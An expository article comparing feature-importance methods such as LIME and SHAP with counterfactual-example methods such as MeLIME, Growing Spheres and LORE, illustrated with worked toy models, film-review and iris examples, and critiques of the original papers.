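# Counterfactual examples from local perturbations as a complement to feature importance

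## What importance scores and counterfactual examples each say about a prediction

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Large classifiers have millions of parameters, and reading the parameters rarely shows why the model assigned a particular input to a particular class. Many explanation methods therefore treat the model as a black box, which a person can query with any input but cannot look inside, and explain one prediction at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as giving a person a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input, such as the words of a text, relate to the model's output.

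The usual procedure starts from the instance, the one input whose prediction needs explaining, and makes many altered copies of it, called perturbed samples. A perturbed sample of a sentence may have a few words missing, and one of a table row may have different values in some columns. The model's outputs on these samples have two common uses. One is to score how much each feature (each word or column) contributed to the prediction. These scores are called feature importances, and sorting them gives a ranking. The other is to look for a counterfactual example, which is a perturbed sample close to the instance on which the model gives a different prediction. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, match the two uses to two questions about a loan. The first is why Alice is not eligible, and the answer is that her income is 20,000 dollars. The second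 is why she is not eligible rather than eligible, and the answer is that she would have qualified with an income of 35,000 dollars.

### Importance scores from LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the perturbed samples and uses its coefficients as the importance scores. Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive, and the instance is "the soup was cold but the waiter was charming", which has seven distinct words. The default version of LIME for text, which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes in detail, works as follows.

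1. Sample. LIME draws a number between one and seven and deletes that many distinct words at random, with all their occurrences. Deleting "was" and "cold" leaves "the soup but the waiter charming". By default it makes 5,000 such samples and queries the model on each.
2. Weight by closeness. The weight of a sample depends only on how many distinct words it lacks. At the default setting, a sample lacking one of the seven words has weight 0.96, a sample lacking two has 0.83, and a sample lacking six has 0.05.
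3. Fit. LIME codes each sample as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per word, for present or absent. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from these digits.
4. Read the coefficients. A large negative coefficient for "cold" means that, across the weighted samples, the probability of "positive" tended to be lower when "cold" was there.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

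$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate simple model from the family $G$ (linear models in this case), $z$ is a perturbed sample, $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and for text it caps the number of words in the explanation.

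Importance scores can reveal a fault that isn't apparent from a classifier's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

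A table row needs a different kind of perturbation because a column cannot be left out. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. LIME divides the range of each column into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. To make a perturbed row, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. The digit for a column is one if the new value fell in the same bin as the instance's own value and zero otherwise, so a coefficient applies to a range of values ("income between these two figures") rather than to the exact value. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the black box is linear, the coefficients are proportional to the true ones, which is a minimal requirement for the method.

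SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), defines contribution differently. It starts with the model's average output, the best guess when none of the features are known. It then adds the instance's features one at a time and measures how much each addition changes the expected output. If features interact, the size of the change depends on the order in which they are added, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values and come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide winnings among players. The scores and the starting average add up exactly to the model's output on the instance.

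In practice, SHAP also uses perturbed samples, because it fills in the features not yet added with values from background rows. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it uses a particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty. The two methods differ more in how they average the model's outputs than in the samples they collect.

### Counterfactual examples as a search

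Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that a refused applicant could act on or contest. Their model case is a person whose loan application failed at an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded at £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

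where $y'$ is the output they want and $d$ measures the distance from the instance $x$. The first term punishes an output that misses the target, the second punishes moving far, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In practice they solve the problem, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. They repeat the search from several random starting points, since a single run may get stuck, and the different end points can serve as a set of alternative counterfactuals. They ran it with a standard optimiser for training neural networks, holding the weights still and adjusting the input. That takes gradients from the model, so it requires somewhat more access than a pure query interface offers.

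Everything then hangs on $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the median absolute deviation of its column (the typical gap between a value and the column's median):

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The division makes a change count for less in a column that varies a lot. The plain sum of absolute changes tends to yield solutions that leave most columns unchanged.

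### A model with two features

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1), the sum is 0.55, which is 0.05 above the threshold, so the model outputs 1.

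Any reasonable importance method should rank $x_1$ first, and both LIME and SHAP do. LIME gave $x_1$ a score of 0.34 and $x_2$ a score of 0.07. SHAP gave 0.69 and 0.28 when the background was the training data, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With the median row as the sole background, it gave 1.0 and 0.0. That last result is fragile. Against a background of (0.5, 0.5), setting $x_1$ to 1 brings the model's score to exactly 0.5, which is enough to flip the output, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. If the median of $x_2$ had been slightly below 0.5, neither feature could have flipped the output alone, and they would have split the credit evenly.

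Lowering $x_1$ by 0.12, to 0.88, brings the score to 0.496 and changes the output to 0. Lowering $x_2$ alone to 0.49 brings the score to 0.499 and also changes the output to 0, even though $x_2$ has a SHAP score of 0.0.

LIME's low score for $x_2$ is consistent with the counterfactual because the score averages over many rows, and in most of them $x_1$ is too small for the output to be 1 whatever $x_2$ is. At the instance itself, $x_1$ is at its maximum and $x_2$ determines the output. LIME's default bins also hide some differences between rows. With data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top bin for $x_1$ runs from 0.75 to 1, so LIME encodes the rows (1, 1) and (0.88, 1) identically. The fitted linear model must then give both the same value, although the black box puts them in different classes.

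Mothilal and colleagues also derived importance scores from counterfactual examples by counting how often each feature changed. For the two features, Wachter's search gave scores of 1.0 and 0.975, and DiCE, which generates several deliberately varied counterfactuals at once, gave 0.975 and 0.967. They interpreted these scores as showing that the features were almost equally important. The scores show at least as clearly that both searches changed both features nearly every time, although changing one would have been enough. Counting changes also treats a change of 0.01 the same as one that changed the prediction by itself.

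### Validity, minimality, sparsity and plausibility

Researchers commonly judge counterfactuals by four properties, and the small model is enough to compare them. Validity is whether the proposed change flips the prediction or, over many instances, the share of proposals that do. Minimality is how little the proposal changes the instance under a stated measure of distance. Sparsity is how few features it changes. Papers differ in how they use these terms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, groups distance and sparsity under minimality, while *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) treats them as separate metrics, measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes and sparsity as the number of changed features. Plausibility is whether the altered input resembles data the model could receive in practice.

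| Altered row | Score | Output | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 1) | 0.5005 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.110 |
| (0.88, 1) | 0.4960 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| (0.89, 0.98) | 0.4985 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.112 |
| (0.90, 0.90) | 0.4950 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| (1, 0.49) | 0.4990 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.510 |

The closest row in the table, (0.89, 1), is not valid because it stops just short of the decision boundary, the line where the output switches. Among the valid rows, (0.88, 1) is closest by the sum of changes, while (0.89, 0.98) is closest by straight-line distance, though it changes a second feature. Scaling matters just as much as the choice of distance measure. Flipping the output through $x_2$ alone takes a change 4.5 times as large as flipping it through $x_1$ alone. If $x_2$ typically varied more than 4.5 times as much as $x_1$ in the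 data, the change to $x_2$ would be smaller under the weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues.

Suppose the two features are equal in every real row. Then neither (0.88, 1) nor (1, 0.49) is plausible, because neither could occur. The plausible counterfactual in the table is (0.90, 0.90), which changes both features and is farther away than (0.88, 1) on either measure.

Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. Their first search used plain squared distance and returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the same distance produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the weighted sum of absolute changes, the grade averages did not change, and the first student's counterfactual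 changed only the exam score, from 39 to 34. For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race.

The conflicts between properties remain despite better engineering. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on the same 18 datasets, and none was best on every property. The methods that found the closest counterfactuals, including Wachter's, sometimes placed them where training data are sparse. DiCE was one of the two methods that changed the fewest features. Some combinations of properties are impossible in principle. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can always supply new feature values that change the class whatever values the other features take. A method can guarantee only that substituting the new values into the given instance changes its class.

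Importance scores also depend on how plausible the perturbed samples are, though this is harder to see. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) points out that samples from regions where the black box had no training data can distort the simple model that LIME fits. Nobody would write the review "The soup but the waiter charming", and LIME's default sampling removes at least four of the original sentence's seven words in more than half of the perturbed copies.

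### Many samples in summary, or one sample exactly

An importance ranking summarizes thousands of outputs in a few numbers, which depend on how the method summarizes them. Mardaoui and Garreau varied how steeply LIME's weights fall with distance and tracked its coefficient for the word "came" in one document. The coefficient was negative at a narrow setting and positive at wider ones, and they know of no principled way to choose the setting. SHAP has no such setting, but its values depend on the choice of background rows. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) write in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that a Shapley value does not show whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a different outcome.

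A counterfactual example involves no averaging. Anyone can check this one by running the model on the row (0.88, 1), which returns 0. But it describes only one row, and someone who saw only that row would have no sign that $x_2$ matters. Wachter and colleagues give the same warning about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but the decision may still have depended on race even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

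They illustrate how the two approaches differ with a score that rises and falls along a single variable. Straight lines fitted around the same point slope in opposite directions depending on how wide a range they cover, and one line predicts a score of −10 where the true score is 91.5. A counterfactual search for a score below −10 correctly returns the value 2.15. They still call the approaches "generally incomparable", because the counterfactual point doesn't help someone who wants to know the slope. Experiments are therefore needed to find how often importance scores, which summarize many samples, and a counterfactual, which gives one exact sample, lead to the same features on real models.

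## MeLIME: keeping the samples drawn to compute importances

LIME discards its perturbed samples after computing the importances, although some may have flipped the prediction. MeLIME, which Botari and colleagues developed from LIME, keeps ten of these samples and shows them beside the importance scores, so one round of queries yields both a feature ranking and a few altered inputs.

Botari and colleagues mainly wanted to fix three weaknesses of LIME, and the altered inputs were a by-product. LIME draws samples without regard to where the training data lie, offers little control over the balance between an accurate local model and a readable one, and doesn't specify how many samples to draw. They had already tried to fix the first weakness by drawing a tight boundary around the training data and rejecting samples outside it, but that works only for data with few features. MeLIME instead uses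 the training data to generate the samples.

### How the method works

The user supplies the black-box model, the instance, a generator that samples within a radius $r$ of the instance, a batch size and two tolerances. The method then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of perturbed samples from the generator.
2. Query the black box on each of them.
3. If the black box uses features that a person can't read, rewrite each sample in features that a person can. A text classifier may take lists of numbers as input, for instance, while the explanation should refer to words.
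4. Fit a simple local model to all the samples so far and read the importances from it.
5. Draw another batch and refit, until the importances settle.
6. Report the importances, along with the five samples that have the highest score for the class in question and the five that have the lowest.

The local model can be linear, as in LIME, or a small decision tree. MeLIME can also group the samples by the feature they alter and report the mean, median and standard deviation of the black box's outputs in each group, without fitting a local model.

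To decide when the importances have settled, MeLIME compares them before and after the latest batch:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\dim(A)}\,\lVert\alpha_2-\alpha_1\rVert_1$$

$\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the old and new lists of importances and $\dim(A)$ is the length of each list, so $\delta$ is the average absolute change per score. Sampling continues until $\delta$ falls to a chosen tolerance and the local model's fitting error has settled. The paper's pseudocode reverses both inequalities, so a program that followed it literally would stop when the error and the changes were large and continue when they were small. The accompanying text states the conditions correctly.

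A small $\delta$ means that the last batch hardly changed the scores, but the scores may still be inaccurate. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so it changes the scores less even if the batches disagree as much as before. If the scores are plain averages over equal batches, the typical error after $k+1$ batches is $\sqrt{k}$ times the typical size of the last change, or four times after 17 batches.

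Botari and colleagues use "counterfactual" loosely, for samples that strengthen the model's existing prediction as well as samples that weaken it. Step 6 does not guarantee that any of the ten samples will flip the prediction.

### Four generators

The generator determines which samples count as near the instance. Botari and colleagues tried four.

KDEGen is for tables with few columns. It is named after kernel density estimation, which estimates where data are dense by placing a small bell curve on every data point. The generator finds all training rows within distance $r$ of the instance, picks one at random and adds a little bell-curve noise to it. New rows therefore cluster where real rows do. If no training row lies within $r$, as may happen with an unusual instance, the generator has no row to add noise to.

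KDEPCAGen is for tables with more columns. It first uses principal component analysis to describe each row by its position along the few directions in which the data vary most. It then draws a new point in that smaller space, as KDEGen would, and converts the point back into the original columns.

For images, VAEGen uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks fitted to the training images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. VAEGen encodes the instance, adds a random amount between $-r$ and $r$ to each number, and decodes the result.

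Word2VecGen is for text. Word2vec assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a collection of texts. The generator picks one word of the sentence at random and replaces it with a random word whose vector lies within $r$ of the original word's vector.

Of the four generators, only Word2VecGen changes a single feature at a time. The others usually change every column or pixel at once, so their counterfactual examples are rarely sparse. The user also has to choose the radius $r$, which is a distance in a different space for each generator. Choosing how large to make $r$ is another form of LIME's unsolved problem of how fast the weights should fall with distance.

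### The spiral, the flower and the handwritten five

Botari and colleagues built an artificial problem to show how badly unrealistic samples can mislead LIME. The data points lie along a quarter turn of a spiral, with a little noise:

$$x_1=\theta\cos\theta,\qquad x_2=\theta\sin\theta,\qquad 2\pi\le\theta\le 2.5\pi$$

A neural network learned to predict almost perfectly the length of the spiral up to each point. The instance is (0, 8), close to the spiral's outer end. There the curve runs nearly parallel to the $x_1$ axis, so a small step along it changes $x_1$ almost eight times as much as $x_2$. The length grows by about one unit for every unit that $x_1$ falls. A good explanation should therefore rank $x_1$ first and give it a negative sign.

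LIME ranked $x_2$ first. In *Spiral Problem*, the notebook that Botari and colleagues published with their code, LIME also gave $x_1$ a positive sign, the opposite of the true direction. They turned off LIME's default binning, so it drew the coordinates from normal distributions and placed many samples away from the spiral, where the network had no training data and its outputs mean little. The network predicted a length of 32.55 at the instance. LIME's local model predicted 53.73, although the spiral in the training data is nowhere longer than about 32.5.

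MeLIME, using KDEGen with a radius of 1, ranked $x_1$ first and gave it the correct negative sign. The example is deliberately extreme, since the real data lie on a thin curve and nearly all the space around it is empty. It shows that changing the sampler alone can reverse a ranking, but not how often that happens with ordinary tabular data.

The second test used a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, each described by the length and width of its sepals and petals. Botari and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and it reached 97% accuracy on held-out flowers. They explained its prediction for one flower, with sepals of 6.0 by 3.0 cm and petals of 5.0 by 1.5 cm. They expected the petal measurements to rank highest in importance because petal size separates the two most similar species, versicolor and virginica.

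For this flower, both a linear local model and a decision tree ranked the petal measurements highest when MeLIME used KDEPCAGen, and LIME's explanation was similar. Realistic sampling mainly improved the fit to the forest's output, where LIME was off by about 0.12 and MeLIME by at most 0.04.

LIME's error on that flower was smaller than some others on the same dataset. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) examined the iris example in LIME's online tutorial, which also explains a random forest. In about 20% of the explanations, LIME's local model differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4, which is enough that the two could lead to different decisions.

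Botari and colleagues also explained one image of a handwritten five, which a neural network had classified correctly. Using VAEGen and a linear local model, MeLIME produced a map of the pixels that supported "five" and the empty patches that would make that prediction less likely if filled in. Closing the top loop, for example, would push the prediction towards nine. The images MeLIME kept showed altered digits alongside the map. Botari and colleagues compared the map side by side with those of eight other methods for the same image and judged it more informative. They didn't measure the difference, and a judgement by eye on one digit is weak support for a general claim.

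### Ten altered versions of a film review

The text experiment best shows what the kept samples add. Botari and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of 10,662 short film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and it classified 75% of the rest correctly. They explained its prediction for the sentence "the movie's thesis – elegant technology for the masses – is surprisingly refreshing", which it gave a 0.710 probability of being positive. They list the ten samples that MeLIME kept, each of which replaces one word.

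| Word replaced | Altered phrase | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (second) | for touching masses | 0.823 | positive |
| the (first) | touching movie's thesis | 0.823 | positive |
| movie's | the touching thesis | 0.821 | positive |
| the (second) | for wonderful masses | 0.820 | positive |
| the (first) | wonderful movie's thesis | 0.820 | positive |
| refreshing | surprisingly unfunny | 0.492 | negative |
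| refreshing | surprisingly pretentious | 0.491 | negative |
| refreshing | surprisingly dull | 0.470 | negative |
| refreshing | surprisingly heavy-handed | 0.468 | negative |
| elegant | ill-conceived technology | 0.466 | negative |

The five samples with scores below 0.5 flip the prediction and are counterfactual examples. Four of them replace "refreshing" and one replaces "elegant". The other five only make the classifier more confident. Four of those replace "the", two for each of its two occurrences, and one replaces "movie's".

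To compute the importances, Botari and colleagues used the option that fits no model and averages the classifier's outputs for each position in the sentence. "Refreshing" had high importance and a negative sign. The negative sign means that replacing the word tends to lower the score, which is not what a negative coefficient means in LIME.

That average doesn't show whether any replacement lowers the score enough to change the prediction. The altered sentences do, and they show which replacements do so. The lowest score in the table, 0.466, belongs to a sentence that still contains "refreshing" but not "elegant", so the positive prediction did not depend on "refreshing" alone, as its high importance might suggest.

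Changing one word was enough to make the classifier's prediction negative, but only narrowly. MeLIME keeps the lowest scores it finds, so no replacement it tried took the score below 0.466.

Users can also learn about the classifier itself from the samples that raise the score. Describing the masses as "wonderful" does not praise the film, but it raises the score from 0.710 to 0.820. Botari and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the classifier less. Their code for the experiment, in the notebook *Short sentiment snippets (the Pang/Lee Rotten Tomatoes dataset)*, uses a Naive Bayes classifier. The score rises because this model adds up evidence from the words in a sentence and ignores their order, so "wonderful" counts the same wherever it appears.

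This also explains the repeated scores in the table. "For wonderful masses" and "wonderful movie's thesis" produce sentences with the same words, and both score 0.820. The two sentences in which "touching" replaces "the" also share the same words and the same score. The five samples that raise the score therefore give the classifier only three different inputs.

In these cases, it hardly matters which word is replaced. Replacing "the" with "touching" gives 0.823, and replacing "movie's" with "touching" gives 0.821. Nearly all of the rise comes from the new word, so an importance score for "the" would mostly reflect the words the generator happened to put there. The score for "refreshing" has the same problem. Replacing it with "dull" removes a positive word and adds a negative one, and the score can't separate the two effects. LIME's deletions would be more useful for measuring the effect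 of removing "refreshing", since they add no new word.

### Why word2vec suggests opposites

The generator is meant to stay close to the original sentence, but it can offer "dull" for "refreshing" because word2vec learns its vectors only from context. *run word2vec*, a tutorial for a widely used software version, describes nearby vectors as belonging to words with similar meanings "based on context". Its example is that "strong" lies near "powerful" and far from "Paris". But opposites also share contexts. A reviewer can call a film surprisingly refreshing or surprisingly dull with the same surrounding words, so word2vec often places the two words close together.

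Sampling opposites as well as synonyms helps find counterfactual examples, because synonyms alone would leave the sentiment of most sentences unchanged and seldom flip the prediction. But it complicates the importances, because the average for a position depends on the mix of synonyms and opposites within the radius. A positive word with many negative neighbours will look more important than an equally positive word with few.

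Some of the replacements are poor, such as "touching" and "wonderful" for "the", and another run of the same experiment produced "surprisingly mess". Botari and colleagues trained the word vectors on about 8,500 short reviews, which is very little text for word2vec and may explain the strange neighbours. The generator also compares each new word only with the word it replaces and doesn't check whether the whole sentence still reads naturally. As a result, MeLIME produced several sentences that a reviewer would be unlikely to write, even though it was designed to avoid unrealistic samples.

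### What the selection rule misses

MeLIME selects samples by their scores, whereas a counterfactual search usually looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. These criteria can favor different samples. Take the earlier model with two features and treat its sum, $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$, as the score. Starting from (1, 1), the row (0.88, 1) only just flips the output, with a total change of 0.12 and a score of 0.496. The row (0.5, 0.5) also flips it, with a total change of 1.0 and a score of 0.275. MeLIME would select the second row over the first. A larger radius worsens the problem by including samples further beyond the decision boundary.

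The problem is less visible in the film review because Word2VecGen changes one word at a time, so every sample differs from the original by the same number of words. This is due to the generator, not the selection rule. With the other generators, only the radius limits the size of the changes.

If the radius is too small, there can be no samples across the decision boundary. MeLIME still reports the five lowest-scoring samples, but none of them is a counterfactual example. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* argues that the samples for a counterfactual explanation should extend from the instance to the nearest points on the boundary. MeLIME does not check whether its samples extend that far.

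The kept samples also cannot show how often changing a word flips the prediction. Suppose that 200 words lie within the radius of "refreshing". The table could look the same whether four of them flipped the prediction or 150 did, because the rule keeps only five low-scoring samples in either case. MeLIME could report the share of flips for each word without further queries, because it has already queried the model on the full set of samples. The rule also does not depend on whether a user could have guessed a sample's result from the importances, which is the criterion the later method Polyjuice uses.

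MeLIME can keep different samples from run to run. In the film-review notebook, all five low-scoring samples replace "refreshing". They include "mess", with a score of 0.494, but not "ill-conceived", which replaces "elegant" and has the lowest score in the paper's table. The four samples in both lists have matching scores, so the classifier was almost certainly the same. Either the notebook's run never drew "ill-conceived", or newly trained word vectors put it outside the radius. A user who saw only the notebook's list would not learn that replacing "elegant" can also flip the prediction.

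At the batch size used there, MeLIME is likely to miss some replacements by chance. The sentence has 14 positions, counting punctuation, and each batch contains 50 samples, which gives three or four replacements per position. The stopping rule is based on the importances, which are averages and can stabilise long before MeLIME has tried every neighbour of every word.

Botari and colleagues read the ten sentences as support for the importances, since the most extreme sentences replace the words that the explanation ranks highest. But this check is not fully independent, because the importance of a position is the mean score of the samples that altered it, and the ten sentences are the extremes of those same samples. A position that produces several very low scores will tend to have a low mean, so some agreement is built in. A fresh set of samples, or a different way of altering the sentence,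 would have been a proper test of the importances. The evidence for using MeLIME on text comes from one sentence and a classifier that gets one review in four wrong.

### Later tests and extensions

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison in *Locally Invariant Explanations* while testing their own method, LINEX. They measured the average gap between the outputs of the black box and the local model at the instance being explained. The table gives the results for LIME and MeLIME, averaged over several settings of how quickly the weights fall with distance.

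| Data | LIME | MeLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Small images of clothing | 0.162 | 0.001 |
| Colour photographs | 0.191 | 0.100 |
| Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.029 |

MeLIME has the smaller error on all four, which supports the original claim about fit with far more than a handful of inputs. On the iris flowers, however, the difference is smaller than the standard error of LIME's figure. On the clothing images, MeLIME's error is much smaller, but the two methods didn't fit comparable models. LIME's had five coefficients and used 100 samples per image, while MeLIME's had a coefficient for each of 784 pixels and used 500 samples. A linear model with more coefficients than samples can match the samples almost exactly, whatever the black box does. When Dhurandhar and colleagues applied MeLIME's local models to similar images, the average error rose from 0.001 to 0.277.

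MeLIME also gave similar inputs more similar explanations than LIME did. On the iris flowers, the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 for LIME and 0.219 for MeLIME. LINEX reduced it to 0.024 with MeLIME's kind of samples and to 0.044 with ordinary random noise. It does this by fitting local models to two resampled sets of neighbours. If a feature's coefficients have opposite signs in the two models, LINEX sets its score to zero; otherwise, it takes the smaller value. On this dataset, the way the local model was fitted affected the stability of the scores much more than the realism of the samples did.

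That comparison is somewhat unfair to MeLIME. Dhurandhar and colleagues fixed the number of samples at only ten per flower, so they didn't use MeLIME's rule of sampling until the importances stabilize. They also scored only the importances and didn't examine the samples that MeLIME keeps.

In the experiments, training a generator for realistic sampling took up to an hour on a graphics processor for the clothing images, while LIME needs no such training. The kernel density and autoencoder generators also worked poorly with categorical data, where a column holds labels instead of quantities. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore left MeLIME out of their test on a medical survey with 32 such columns. Data about people, including loan applications, often have many categorical columns, and these are the cases where a person may most want a counterfactual.

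The wider literature offers few other tests. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, reviewed nearly 50 variants of LIME and found no code for half of them. Many of the papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. The review classes MeLIME as a variant that addresses unstable and inaccurate explanations by changing how LIME draws samples and fits the local model. MeLIME has no entry in the column for changes to how the explanation is presented, so the review does not record the examples it keeps.

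*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) also uses realistic samples, but generates them with stronger models. It replaces LIME's greyed-out image patches with whole images from two kinds of generative model, normalizing flows and diffusion models. Both can turn an image into a noise-like code and back, and small changes to the code or the decoding produce realistic variations of the image. Because the whole image changes, POMELO records how much each segment changed, rather than whether it is present or absent, and fits LIME's linear model to those amounts.

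Ademi and colleagues want samples that resemble real data, stay close to the instance and are diverse enough to include different classes. These aims conflict, since samples very close to the instance tend to be realistic but may all belong to its class. Ademi and colleagues measure diversity by how evenly the samples spread over the classes that the model predicts. This measurement would also be useful for MeLIME, because a sampler that never reaches another class can't supply a counterfactual example. POMELO uses its samples only to compute importance scores for the segments.

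## Growing Spheres and LORE: searching around a row of a table

MeLIME samples within a fixed radius, so it may never reach a row that the model puts in another class. Growing Spheres and LORE, two slightly older methods for tables, solve this problem. Growing Spheres widens its search until it finds a row with a different prediction. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate altered rows, about half of which change the prediction, and then summarises them as rules.

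### Growing Spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed Growing Spheres for people who can query a classifier but have no access to its internals or to any data besides the row in question. A doctor with a commercial diagnostic tool might be in that position. The method looks for a row $e$ that gets a different prediction from the instance $x$ at the lowest cost:

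$$c(x,e)=\lVert x-e\rVert_2+\gamma\,\lVert x-e\rVert_0$$

The first term is the straight-line distance, the second is the number of changed features, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to each change. This sum is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a feature changes, so the method handles the two terms one at a time.

1. Draw many rows at random from a small ball of radius $\eta$ around the instance. If any of them flips the prediction, halve the radius and draw again, until none does.
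2. Draw rows from a shell around the ball, then from the next shell out, each of thickness $\eta$, until at least one row flips the prediction. Keep the closest one.
3. Find the feature that changed least in that row and restore its original value. Repeat while the prediction stays flipped, and return the last row that flipped it.

The paper's pseudocode skips the shell between $\eta$ and $2\eta$. After a halving, the nearest known flips are in that shell, so a literal implementation would return a row slightly farther away than necessary.

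The earlier model with two features outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5. The closest point to (1, 1) with a flipped prediction lies just beyond (0.894, 0.976), where both features have changed. Suppose the closest sample is (0.88, 0.97), with a score of 0.493. Setting $x_2$, which changed less, back to 1 raises the score to 0.496, which is still below 0.5, so the prediction stays flipped. Setting $x_1$ back to 1 as well would give the original row, so the method returns (0.88, 1).

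A more thorough search would have given a less sparse answer. Restoring $x_2$ preserves the flip only if $x_1$ is below 0.889. With the paper's settings of 10,000 samples per shell and a thickness of 0.001, the first flips appear within a distance of 0.109, where $x_1$ is still above 0.89, so the method would return a row that changes both features. At the paper's setting of $\gamma=1$, the objective to be minimised is about 2.11 for that row but only 1.12 for (0.88, 1). None of the three steps uses $\gamma$, so nothing steers the search towards the row with the lower value.

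The third step can also stop too early. Suppose the table also has a feature $x_3$ that the model ignores, and the row still differs from the instance by 0.12 in $x_1$ and 0.15 in $x_3$. The method restores $x_1$ first, which flips the prediction back, so it stops and leaves the useless change to $x_3$ in place.

Laugel and colleagues tested Growing Spheres on 39,644 online news articles, each described by 58 numerical features. A random forest predicted whether an article had more than 1,400 shares. To be predicted popular, one article that the forest had classified as unpopular would have needed 2,016 more shares for the least-shared article it linked to, and an average of 913 more for the top articles for its keywords. Across 11,893 test articles, 80% of the counterfactuals changed nine features or fewer, and none changed more than 17.

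Laugel and colleagues also ran Growing Spheres on images of handwritten eights and nines, where it never changed more than 62 of the 784 pixels. Many of the changes opened or closed the lower loop, as expected. But one altered nine that was classified as an eight would still have looked like a noisy nine to a person. Laugel and colleagues accept such results because they want to explain what the classifier does, even if the generated examples are absurd.

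They did not compare these counts with another method's, but Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) later did in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, using 3,755 rows from 21 tables. They used logical solvers, which need full access to the model, to find irreducible sets of columns, where changing the whole set can flip the prediction but changing only part of it cannot. These sets averaged about two columns. Growing Spheres changed 3.5 columns on average for boosted decision trees and 9.8 for small neural networks, so it often changed many more than necessary. The comparison is somewhat harsh because Growing Spheres looks for a nearby counterfactual first, while a solver may move one column across its entire range.

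### LORE

LORE produces rules instead of a single row. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generate the samples with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations. It starts with 500 copies of the instance. In each of ten generations it selects the best-scoring rows, swaps values between some pairs and replaces some values with others that occur in the same column of the data. The score of a row $z$ is

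$$\text{fitness}(z)=\mathbb{1}[b(z)\neq b(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-\mathbb{1}[z=x]$$

where $b$ is the black box, $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and each bracketed term counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A row at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if it flips the prediction and 0.9 if it doesn't. A second run rewards rows that are close to the instance and keep its prediction, which brings the total to 1,000 rows.

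LORE then fits a small decision tree to these rows and the black box's outputs. The branch that the instance follows becomes the rule for its prediction. For the counterfactual rules, LORE looks among the branches that end in the other outcome and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the instance fails.

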